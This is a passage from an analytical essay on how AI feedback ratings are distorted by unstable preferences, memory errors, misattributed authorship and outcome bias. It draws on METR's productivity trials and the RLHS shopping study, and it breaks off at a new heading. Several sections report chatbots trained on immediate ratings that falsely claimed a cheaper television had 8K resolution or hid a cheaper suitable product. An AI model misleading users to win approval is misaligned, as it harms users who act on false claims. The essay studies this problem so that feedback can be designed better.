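Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 cases to the absence of any real preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view.

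A test of framing effects used data from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. The test compared ratings of three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

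The ratings clearly changed, but the reasons are a matter of interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred people's states of mind from the content of the items. They also looked only at inconsistent cases in PRISM, so we can't infer from the 25 out of 44 how many ratings in general lack an underlying preference.

Evaluators who aren't indifferent can also give unstable labels. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, three times over periods of weeks to months. The expert had written the labelling scheme, but their agreement with their own earlier labels was only 0.17 to 0.29 (kappa). This was one person doing an unusual task, but presumably they had opinions about it.

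Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Here they measured inconsistency without repeated items, by dividing the variance of each rater's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected for a random set of prompts. A high ratio might indicate unstable views, but it could also come from a rater who carefully distinguishes mild requests from serious ones within a theme. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the verdicts stricter.

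The 18.6% figure is hard to interpret. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. In the detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters were used, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones were. The 18.6% could be the 17 alone, out of about 91 prompts, or both counts combined, out of about 150. If it is the combined count, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the verdicts. Some verdicts would also change between any two random draws of five people, and the paper gives no figure for that.

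### Telling instability from false memory

If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, much of what looks like misremembering may have another cause. A rater who gives "Hi there!" 10 points one day and 100 another hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. The low agreement between Wu's participants and the existing HH-RLHF labels also fits this explanation.

But a rating can be both given on a whim and misremembered. Someone who picked 10 almost at random may later be sure that they said 80. Such mistakes may even be more likely when people give an answer little thought, because those answers are easy to forget.

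To separate them, researchers would need the original ratings, a second rating of some items, and the rater's recollection of the first rating for others. They would also need to reveal the outcome for a random half of the items. The explanations then predict different results:

| Measurement | If preferences are unstable | If knowing the outcome distorts memory |
|---|---|---|
| Second rating, outcome unknown | Often differs from the first | Mostly matches the first |
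| Recalled rating, outcome unknown | May often be wrong, with no lean towards the outcome | May be wrong, with no lean towards the outcome |
| Recalled rating, outcome known | About as accurate as when the outcome is unknown | Shifts towards the outcome |

Suppose raters who don't know the outcome give the same label again 70% of the time and correctly recall their first label 75% of the time. When they know the outcome, they correctly recall their first label only 60% of the time, and most of the additional errors match the outcome. Knowing the outcome would then account for the 15-point fall in correct recall. The 30% of labels that changed when raters didn't know the outcome would suggest unstable preferences or careless work.

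The second rating has to come from raters who don't know the outcome, because a bad outcome can also give raters a good reason to change their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings only with other ratings, so their results can't show how much false memory there was.

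## What AI users recall about time saved and authorship

Researchers can usually check a rating of an AI answer only against other ratings. They have firmer evidence of how long a task took or who wrote a sentence, because software can log both. In two recent experiments, these logs contradicted what many AI users said afterwards.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers completed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was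 allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free to work without AI.

Before the coin flip for each task, the developers estimated how long the task would take them with AI and without it. In an exit survey, they gave a single number for how much AI had changed the time they needed for the tasks as a whole, such as 2 if AI had made them twice as fast or 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow.

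| | When the figure was given | Average effect of AI on time | A task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Before the coin flip, for each task | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Later estimate | At the end of the study, once | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured time | After each task | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The measured times came from the developers themselves, who logged how long they actively worked on each task before and after another programmer reviewed their code, excluding days spent waiting for the review. They also usually recorded their screens. On the tasks with recordings, AI increased working time by 24% according to the logs and 25% according to the length of the recordings. The developers' task-by-task entries were therefore sound, and they contradicted the overall impression the developers gave at the end.

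The 19% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if AI added only 2%, the later estimate would still be off by 22 percentage points.

The records show that the developers were wrong as a group, but they are much weaker evidence about any one developer. The developers completed an average of about 15 tasks each and never did the same task both with and without AI, so nobody could directly observe how much time AI had saved or added. The researchers roughly estimated that AI slowed down 75% of the developers, so some of those who reported a speedup may have been right.

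The trial also did not test whether developers remembered their forecasts. The exit survey covered what AI had done, not what developers had expected it to do. The exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, and their outline included a question about earlier expectations. But not everyone had to answer every question, and Becker and colleagues didn't compare the answers with the stored forecasts. Hindsight bias is an unlikely explanation for the 20% estimate, because the developers presumably hadn't heard the result yet, and their estimates stayed far from it.

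### Expectations, effort and the sense of time

The later estimate was four points below the forecast, but it would have had to be 43 points below to match the measured effect. One explanation is anchoring, in which an earlier number biases a later judgment towards it. The developers had written down two expected times for every task, and may have based their later estimate more on those expectations than on their experience.

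To test this, METR would have needed some developers who made no forecasts. Without them, it is hard to separate the influence of a written forecast from that of a general belief that AI saves time, which was common in 2025. When the researchers asked outside experts to predict the result, 34 economists expected AI to cut the time by 39% on average, and 54 machine learning experts expected 38%.

The developers misjudged the overall effect of AI, and a poor sense of time doesn't explain this error well. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. They also had some idea of where AI would be most useful, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings.

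They may also have judged time by effort. One developer said working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. In the screen recordings, developers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, reviewing output, waiting and idling. An hour that includes waiting may feel shorter than an hour of solid coding. A sense of less effort could also explain why 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. If they valued easier work, a favourable rating of the tool would have been accurate even though they misjudged the time saved.

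Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined time and effort separately in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, a preregistered study of 1,237 people. Of these, 401 predicted how long it would take to do short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or finding spelling errors. The other 836 did the tasks, alone or with GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran.

On average, people accurately predicted how long the tasks would take them alone, but the tasks took almost a minute longer with AI than they had predicted. AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing on the easy ones. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but it added nearly two, because GPT-4o tended to give long answers that were hard to follow.

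People who used AI nevertheless reported less effort, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Effort and time were only weakly correlated (0.26), so anyone who judges time by effort could easily misjudge it. Yu and colleagues suggest that this contributes to the illusion. But the people who made the predictions in their study hadn't done the tasks, so any influence of effort must have come from earlier experience with AI. The study supports the idea that people start with inflated expectations, but it can't show what happens to those expectations in memory, because it didn't ask anyone to estimate afterwards how much time they had saved.

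The same group's larger paper, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that question. In one of its three preregistered studies, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. In another, people did two tasks, either alone or with AI, and then judged whether more easy tasks would be quicker to do alone. Those who had used AI were less likely to think so, and they chose AI for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Using AI had apparently strengthened the illusion, at least within a single session.

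The evidence on effort is less consistent. In the remaining study, people chose whether to use AI, and those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 versus 1.99 on the seven-point scale). They may have used AI for the tasks they found harder.

Developers may also have remembered the occasions when AI helped more readily than those when it didn't. One of METR's developers thought AI had saved three hours on a task involving an unfamiliar tool, while another reported wasting at least an hour with AI before starting again without it. Because the developers chose to use AI, choice-supportive memory might favour the successes. The trial can't show whether it did, because nobody later asked the developers to recall how individual tasks had gone.

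### Newer tools and less reliable records

The slowdown applies to the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR considered these data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the largest savings, and METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year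 earlier.

The times that developers logged themselves had also become less reliable. Some developers now gave a task to an AI agent and worked on something unrelated until it finished, so they had difficulty saying how long the first task had taken. In the original trial, logged times were a good check on people's impressions partly because recordings confirmed the logs.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. It asked how AI changed the *value* of their work, since people may use AI to quickly finish many tasks that weren't worth much. The median answers, published in May, were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and would multiply it by 2.5 in March 2027.

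People gave the 2025 figure from memory about a year later, and there is no answer from that time to compare it with. The figure doesn't contradict the trial, which involved other people and measured time. The steady rise from 1.3 to 2 may mean that AI became more useful at that rate, or people may have started from their present view and reasoned that older tools must have helped less.

METR's quality checks couldn't distinguish between these explanations. METR treated remembering more value from AI in 2025 than in 2026 as a possible sign of bad data. This kind of check flags implausible histories, so it can miss false memories that are plausible. It had little effect on the results, since METR removed only 10 of 359 responses for all reasons combined.

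METR hopes to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they later report. If it also asked them to recall their 2026 answers, it could measure how much their memories had shifted.

Few studies allow a direct comparison between impressions and measurements. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, self-reported and vendor-reported gains are the highest and independently measured effects the lowest, with roughly seventy percentage points between the extremes. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), another review, also found that perceived results were more positive than objective ones. But most of these figures come from different people using different tools. The only study METR knew of that had surveyed and measured the same people on the same question was its own 2025 trial.

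Even when researchers have both self-reports and activity records, the records may not measure what people were asked about. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had increased their productivity. Logs from code editors showed that the amount people typed each month grew faster among AI users than among others. But people can type more without getting more done, so the logs are weak evidence that the developers were right.

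People may also give AI too little credit. In another note from February 2026, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent, which gave speedups of about 1.5 to 13 times. Several of the staff also estimated their own speedup, at the end of the day or the following morning, and all of their estimates were lower than the figure from the transcripts.

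In this case, METR's staff may have been closer to the truth. In a check on 34 estimates, the language model usually gave longer times than people did, which would exaggerate the speedup. The staff also knew about the 2025 trial, and in the May survey they reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing that people tend to overestimate the benefits of AI may have made them more accurate or too cautious.

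METR's more recent work depends less on people's impressions. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot measured progress by the program's running time, so nobody had to estimate it. However, it had no group working without AI, only a comparison of two models, so it doesn't directly update the 2025 result.

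METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also used surveys. As Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR combined employees' answers with internal performance data and other records. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the conclusion depends on employees' answers.

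### Whose idea was it?

People who work with a chatbot may also forget who contributed what. Psychologists call memory for where something came from *source memory*. Someone can recognise a sentence and still be wrong about its source.

According to the source monitoring framework, people often infer where a memory came from using its qualities, such as what a page looked like or the effort of thinking something through. When such details are missing, they rely on weaker clues, such as how familiar an idea feels. The students in Mather and colleagues' experiments made a similar inference when they assigned attractive features to the option they had chosen.

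*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested source memory after AI use in a preregistered experiment with 184 people. Participants came up with five ideas, each in a few keywords, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They then wrote a sentence explaining each of their 40 ideas.

Participants could use a chatbot, GPT-4.1 mini, for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. In this two-by-two design, each idea could come from the person alone or with AI, and so could each sentence. When collecting ideas with AI, people could only paste in the chatbot's text and delete parts of it, and when working alone they couldn't paste anything, so the researchers had a clear record of how each idea originated.

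About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen, all without the original keywords. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then answered the same question about the wording. Fewer than 10% had guessed beforehand that the second session would involve remembering their earlier work.

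| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model and may be somewhat too high. The raw share of correct answers was 65.8% for ideas and 72.8% for sentences, and the figure for sentences is lower than any in the last column.

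People were least accurate about ideas that came from the chatbot but that they had put into their own words. They were right only 37.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they claimed most of these ideas as their own. Zindulka and colleagues express the drop from 92.4% as a 95% fall in the odds of a correct answer, from about 12 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1.

They conclude that memory is better when people use AI for both steps or for neither. That may be true, but a simple guessing strategy could also produce the results for ideas. People who don't remember where an idea came from could look at the sentence and assume that whoever wrote it also had the idea. They would be right whenever the two sources matched and wrong whenever they didn't. Many participants did use such clues, with 58.2% mentioning style, such as tone or grammar, when asked how they had decided. Their good results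 for ideas when both the idea and the sentence came from AI are therefore only partial evidence of good memory.

Zindulka and colleagues also used a multinomial model, a type that other researchers have used to separate memory from reconstruction in hindsight bias. The results suggest that when people recognised a sentence, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the wording 62% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, crediting themselves with the idea in 57% of guesses and AI with the wording in 60%. The model treats ideas and wording separately, so it can't show how far people inferred one source from the other.

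Participants overestimated how well they had done by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These figures are relative, so someone who got 60% of the ideas right would typically have guessed about 67%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the actual score also counted whether people had correctly rejected unfamiliar sentences, while participants estimated only how many sources they had identified.

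People's confidence in individual answers was also unhelpful where errors were most common, which was on AI ideas they had put in their own words. Their confidence in those answers averaged 80 out of 100 and was practically the same whether they were right or wrong. Asking users to report only the contributions they feel sure about would therefore do little to correct these mistakes.

The experiment used short texts written in a single session, and participants couldn't look at their chat history. Someone who spends weeks on a report may remember its main ideas better, or may find it harder after many revisions to tell their own contributions from the AI's. Zindulka and colleagues didn't test programming, where an AI agent may now do much of the work without the user watching each step.

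### Praise and blame for the wrong author

Zindulka and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate the chatbot, so any effect on feedback is an inference, but an effect seems likely whenever a company asks people to judge an assistant's contribution from memory. Suppose a chatbot proposes a plan, and a user writes it up and later remembers it as their own. The user will blame themselves if the plan fails and take the credit if it succeeds, so neither outcome will affect the chatbot's rating. When a chatbot writes up the user's idea, the user can instead remember the idea as the chatbot's and give it undeserved credit or blame.

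A rough calculation suggests that this could make some feedback almost useless. If a user wrote up 100 of a chatbot's ideas, and the chatbot wrote up 100 of the user's, then at the rates in the experiment the user would later credit the chatbot with 38 of the first group and 36 of the second. About half of the ideas they remembered as the chatbot's would be their own. If a developer asked whether the chatbot's ideas had been better than the user's, the developer would learn very little from the answer, because each remembered group would be a nearly even mixture of both.

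This assumes that people recognise all the ideas and that their mistakes about who came up with an idea don't depend on its quality. If they tend to claim good ideas and disown bad ones, the chatbot would look worse than it was. If they expect AI to produce better ideas than they do, they might do the reverse. The experiment can't show which is more likely, because it didn't measure the ideas' quality.

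People remembered better when they had used AI for both steps or for neither, so they would mix up their own ideas and the chatbot's less often. If all four conditions contributed equal numbers of ideas, about 27% of the ideas credited to the chatbot would have come from the user. Ratings of wording would also be more trustworthy than ratings of ideas, so a survey might accurately measure whether a chatbot writes clearly but not whether its ideas are useful.

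The problem affects some kinds of feedback much more than others. If a user clicks a thumbs-up button below a chatbot's reply, the software attaches the rating to that reply, and the user doesn't have to remember who wrote it. The risk arises when someone later rates a finished document, answers a survey about the past month or explains to a manager why a project failed. The chat history or another record of who wrote what could then show which contributions the person is judging. Such a record would be less useful for tracing an idea that the user read in one conversation and reworded elsewhere.

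## Ratings collected after the outcome is known

A user who clicks thumbs-up below a chatbot's reply often can't tell yet whether the reply was good. Someone who takes an AI's advice on which television to buy, for example, finds out when the television arrives. This is a reason to ask for ratings later, even though learning the outcome can distort people's memory of what they first thought.

### The case for asking later

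Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make the strongest case for later ratings, and illustrate it with a shopping example. A customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution and asks the shop's chatbot, which can see details that the customer can't:

| Television | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings customers gave at the end of each conversation. This version said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought B. The researchers trained another version on ratings customers gave after learning whether their purchase met their needs. That version correctly recommended C.

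Immediate ratings encourage the false answer because it is better news. A customer who believes that B has 8K resolution expects to save $428 and will probably rate the chatbot highly. Liang and colleagues argue that the value of advice depends on what happens when people follow it, so an immediate rating is partly a prediction, which the AI's own words influence. Training on these ratings then rewards the AI for raising people's hopes, whether or not its advice helps them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it.

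There are signs of the same problem outside the laboratory. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, looking for ones that might give users false beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues didn't collect later ratings, so we don't know how many thumbs-up ratings users would have taken back.

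### How hindsight simulation works

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice could harm them. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops, each of which offers three products.
2. After each conversation, the customer buys a product or leaves.
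3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator who has seen the conversations and the outcomes says which shop gave better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these preferences.

With *partial* hindsight, the evaluator learns only about the product the customer bought, while *oracle* hindsight covers all the products. In the main experiments, one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, was the customer, the evaluator and the world model, though people could also act as the evaluators. For each task, the model supplied 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

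The simulation can help even if it is inaccurate. The world model's input doesn't include what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't get a better simulated outcome by exaggerating. Errors in the simulation may still teach the chatbot something false about televisions, but they give it no incentive to deceive.

### What the theory assumes

Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as the sum of all the rewards that follow the conversation, with a reward t steps later multiplied by γ^t, where γ is below 1. Hindsight that covers only N steps leaves out the later rewards. If each reward lies between r_min and r_max, the measured difference in utility between two versions of an AI is wrong by at most

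γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

For example, if γ is 0.9 and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10. The error could be as large as 9 with no hindsight, but only 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. These are upper limits, so they show only that immediate ratings might be badly wrong.

The main theorem applies this limit to an evaluator's choices. It assumes the evaluator is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they prefer one sequence of events to another with probability σ(β(R − R′)). Here R and R′ are the two sequences' total rewards, β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better one, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. With enough hindsight, the evaluator's choices come as close as we like to those of someone who could see the entire future.

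Such an evaluator makes random mistakes but has no systematic bias. The theorem therefore assumes that people judge fairly in hindsight, so it can't be evidence that they do. It also concerns evaluators who compare what actually happened. If the same good advice turns out well once and badly another time because of luck, a perfect evaluator of this kind prefers the case that turned out well.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

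The researchers scored each customer's choice by its "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. In the television example, C would score 1 and A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

They trained chatbots with two common methods: PPO, which uses a reward model, and DPO, which learns from the preferences directly. For the smaller chatbot, Llama-2-7B, the averages with simulated customers were:

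| Training method | Ratings used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate ratings were almost perfectly satisfied, yet they would have been better off buying nothing. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have released the worse chatbot. Hindsight training also worked when the researchers replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, although true utility with PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12.

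They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited through Prolific, using ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. Everyone also gave a second rating.

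| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings didn't show which chatbot was better, but the second ratings clearly did. However, participants didn't spend their own money or live with a disappointing television. Sessions typically took about five minutes, so the study shows how people react to learning one decisive fact, but not how they would rate advice months later.

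The training also relied on a language model's estimates of what customers prefer. In a separate check, the model's estimates matched the majority preference among 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of matching all ten.

Collecting ratings after the outcome is known removes the reward for a lie only if the outcome exposes the lie. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, when a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher, which did have adjustable racks, and so knew of no reason to complain. An evaluator who learned only about that purchase would have given the chatbot a good rating.

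### The same decision, judged by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. It differs from hindsight bias, which affects how predictable the result seems. Someone can know the exact odds and still think less of a gamble because it lost.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, good outcomes raised ratings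 by 0.70 points.

Students saw both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which probably made the effect smaller. Seven of the eight students who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias anyway.

In another of their experiments, 40 students judged simple gambles. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. The students knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that he had no information they lacked. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

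The bias also affected predictions about the decision-maker. Baron and Hershey told 29 students that the physician had not performed the operation and had no extra information. Students who agreed that outcomes shouldn't affect their predictions still rated physicians' expected future competence about 3 points out of 100 higher after a good result. A team that judges an AI model by a few memorable successes or failures could make the same mistake.

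The effect has replicated well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered study in which 692 people rated the decision in the bypass case, each seeing only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the physician had. Because everyone learned an outcome, the study can't show how much of the gap came from praise for success rather than blame for failure.

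Most of these participants thought outcomes *should* count, unlike the students in 1988. The average answer was about 4.3 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". The 44 who disagreed also showed the bias, with ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. So if an annotation project only asks whether an AI's advice was good, many raters will probably think they should judge it by how things turned out.

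Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, found the same pattern in 2,058 American adults, whose ratings averaged 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. When the same people rated the same version again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The printed questionnaire suggests that the success group read that 8% of patients die from the operation and the failure group read 2%, which would mean that people gave the lower rating to the safer decision.

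### When a bad result is fair evidence

Raters should sometimes take results into account. Baron and Hershey point out that a result can be good evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Everyone who read the bypass case knew about the 8% risk, so they learned nothing new about the decision from the man's death. In the shopping study, however, the chatbot could see the product details and customers couldn't. A customer who learned that a television lacked 8K resolution also learned that the chatbot had made a baseless claim, so they were right to lower their rating.

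According to *Judgment by Outcomes* (Lipshitz, 1995), a paper by Hershey and Baron criticised other studies for failing to show that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz replied that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether they are wrong to do so. Someone who trains an AI on such judgments does have to decide whether they are wrong, because the reward model will learn from them either way.

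### Good advice and a missed flight

Suppose a traveller asks an AI how to get to the airport and receives two answers. One recommends the train, which arrives in time on 90% of days, and the other recommends the bus, which arrives in time on 60%. The traveller takes the train, it breaks down, and they miss their flight. When asked afterwards which answer was better, they choose the one that recommended the bus.

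The stored label doesn't record the 90% or the breakdown. A reward model trained on this label alone would learn to score the bus answer higher, and would keep widening the gap as long as training continued. A rater who knew the odds but not the result would have given the opposite label.

With enough labels, the effect of bad luck averages out. Suppose the train gets travellers there in time nine times out of ten, and they prefer the train answer when it does and the bus answer when it doesn't. Then nine labels favour the train for every one that favours the bus, and a well-trained model still favours the train.

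This works only if the dataset contains successes and failures in their true proportions. Of 1,000 travellers who take the train, about 100 will miss their flights. If half of those send in a rating but only 5% of the other 900 do, 50 ratings will favour the bus and 45 the train. Incident reviews are even more one-sided because, as Baron and Hershey observe, people rarely hold inquiries into decisions that turned out well. Many prompts also occur only once, so the model has to learn from similar questions. In addition, one cause, such as a rail strike, can produce many failures at once.

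Bad advice can get high ratings through luck in the same way. If an assistant tells people to update their computers without making a backup, most will save time and be pleased. Training on their hindsight ratings would teach the model to give the same advice again. The occasional user who loses everything can give only the lowest score on the scale, however serious the loss.

Something similar happens when AI systems learn from their own experience. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 language models on made-up tasks with two tools, one of which had clearly been more reliable over hundreds of runs. A model wrote a lesson from a previous run, then a new session of the same model read the lesson and the full record and chose a tool. When the better tool had just failed by chance, models that read a lesson about that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared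 with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant note.

Most of the effect came from tasks where the record didn't state that failures were independent, so some of these choices may have been reasonable caution about a possible fault. Telling the models to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome reduced the rate to 7.5%. These models were writing notes, not being trained on ratings, but the result suggests that an instruction to disregard luck helps only partly.

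### Three questions that one rating can't answer

Collecting ratings after the outcome is known can be the best way to expose a misleading chatbot, but it can also penalize good advice, because a rating can measure different things. The table assumes that television B turned out not to have 8K resolution.

| Question | Television B | The missed flight | Effect of asking later |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good was the result? | Bad | Bad | Helps, because the rater has seen the result |
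| How good was the answer, given what could be known? | Bad, because the chatbot had the product details | Good, because the train had the best odds | Helps if the result exposes a false claim, but misleads if the result was bad luck |
| What did the rater think at the time? | Probably that it was a good answer | Probably that it was a good answer | Can't recover it without an earlier record |

Outcome bias and hindsight bias can both distort the answer to the middle question. The traveller may blame the advice just because they missed the flight, and may also feel that anyone could have seen the breakdown coming. Baron and Hershey expected the two biases to reinforce each other in real life, where people rarely know the exact odds.

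Simulation has an advantage over real follow-up because a world model can run the same advice many times. An evaluator who saw ten simulated journeys, nine of them on time, could judge the train answer much better than one who saw a single breakdown. Liang and colleagues aim for this kind of average by repeatedly sampling outcomes during training. The average would answer the middle question only if the simulated odds matched what the AI could have known.

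Their experiments don't test this, because luck had almost no effect on the results. A product either met the requirement or didn't, and the formula for true utility has no term for a sensible choice that turns out badly. Some features were marked "not specified", which made the chatbot uncertain, but the formula still scored only the purchase. Good answers and good results therefore nearly always coincided. The study shows that hindsight ratings can discourage false claims, but not how often they would penalise sound advice that fails.

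Participants in the human study gave their first rating before learning the result, so the study has some evidence of what they thought at the time. Without that rating, the researchers would have had only the 2.65 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and could not have known that the same people had first given it 3.74. This is a good reason to collect both ratings. But the first rating measured satisfaction with the service, and participants never said how likely they thought the product was to meet their needs. The study therefore gives only indirect evidence that the chatbot had inflated their expectations.

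The participants' ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65 because they had learned something new, and nobody asked them to recall their first rating, so the drop also isn't a memory error. If the researchers had asked them at the end to repeat their first rating, they could also have measured how much learning the result changed people's memory of it.

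## Judgments locked before the outcome in forensics, medicine and forecasting

Liang and colleagues could compare two ratings from the same shopper because they had stored the first one before the shopper learned the result. That first rating was a locked judgment, which a person records before seeing further information and can't edit afterwards. People can still change their minds, but they record the new view as a separate entry and leave the original unchanged.

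Fingerprint examiners, radiologists and forecasters each have their own version:

| Practice | First judgment | What comes later | Where a change of mind goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint examination at the FBI | Features marked on the crime-scene print | The suspect's print | A second photograph |
| Sequential reader study | The radiologist's unaided reading | The computer's output | A second reading |
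| Written forecasts | A number or probability, with a date | The outcome | A new forecast |

### The fingerprint on the detonator bag

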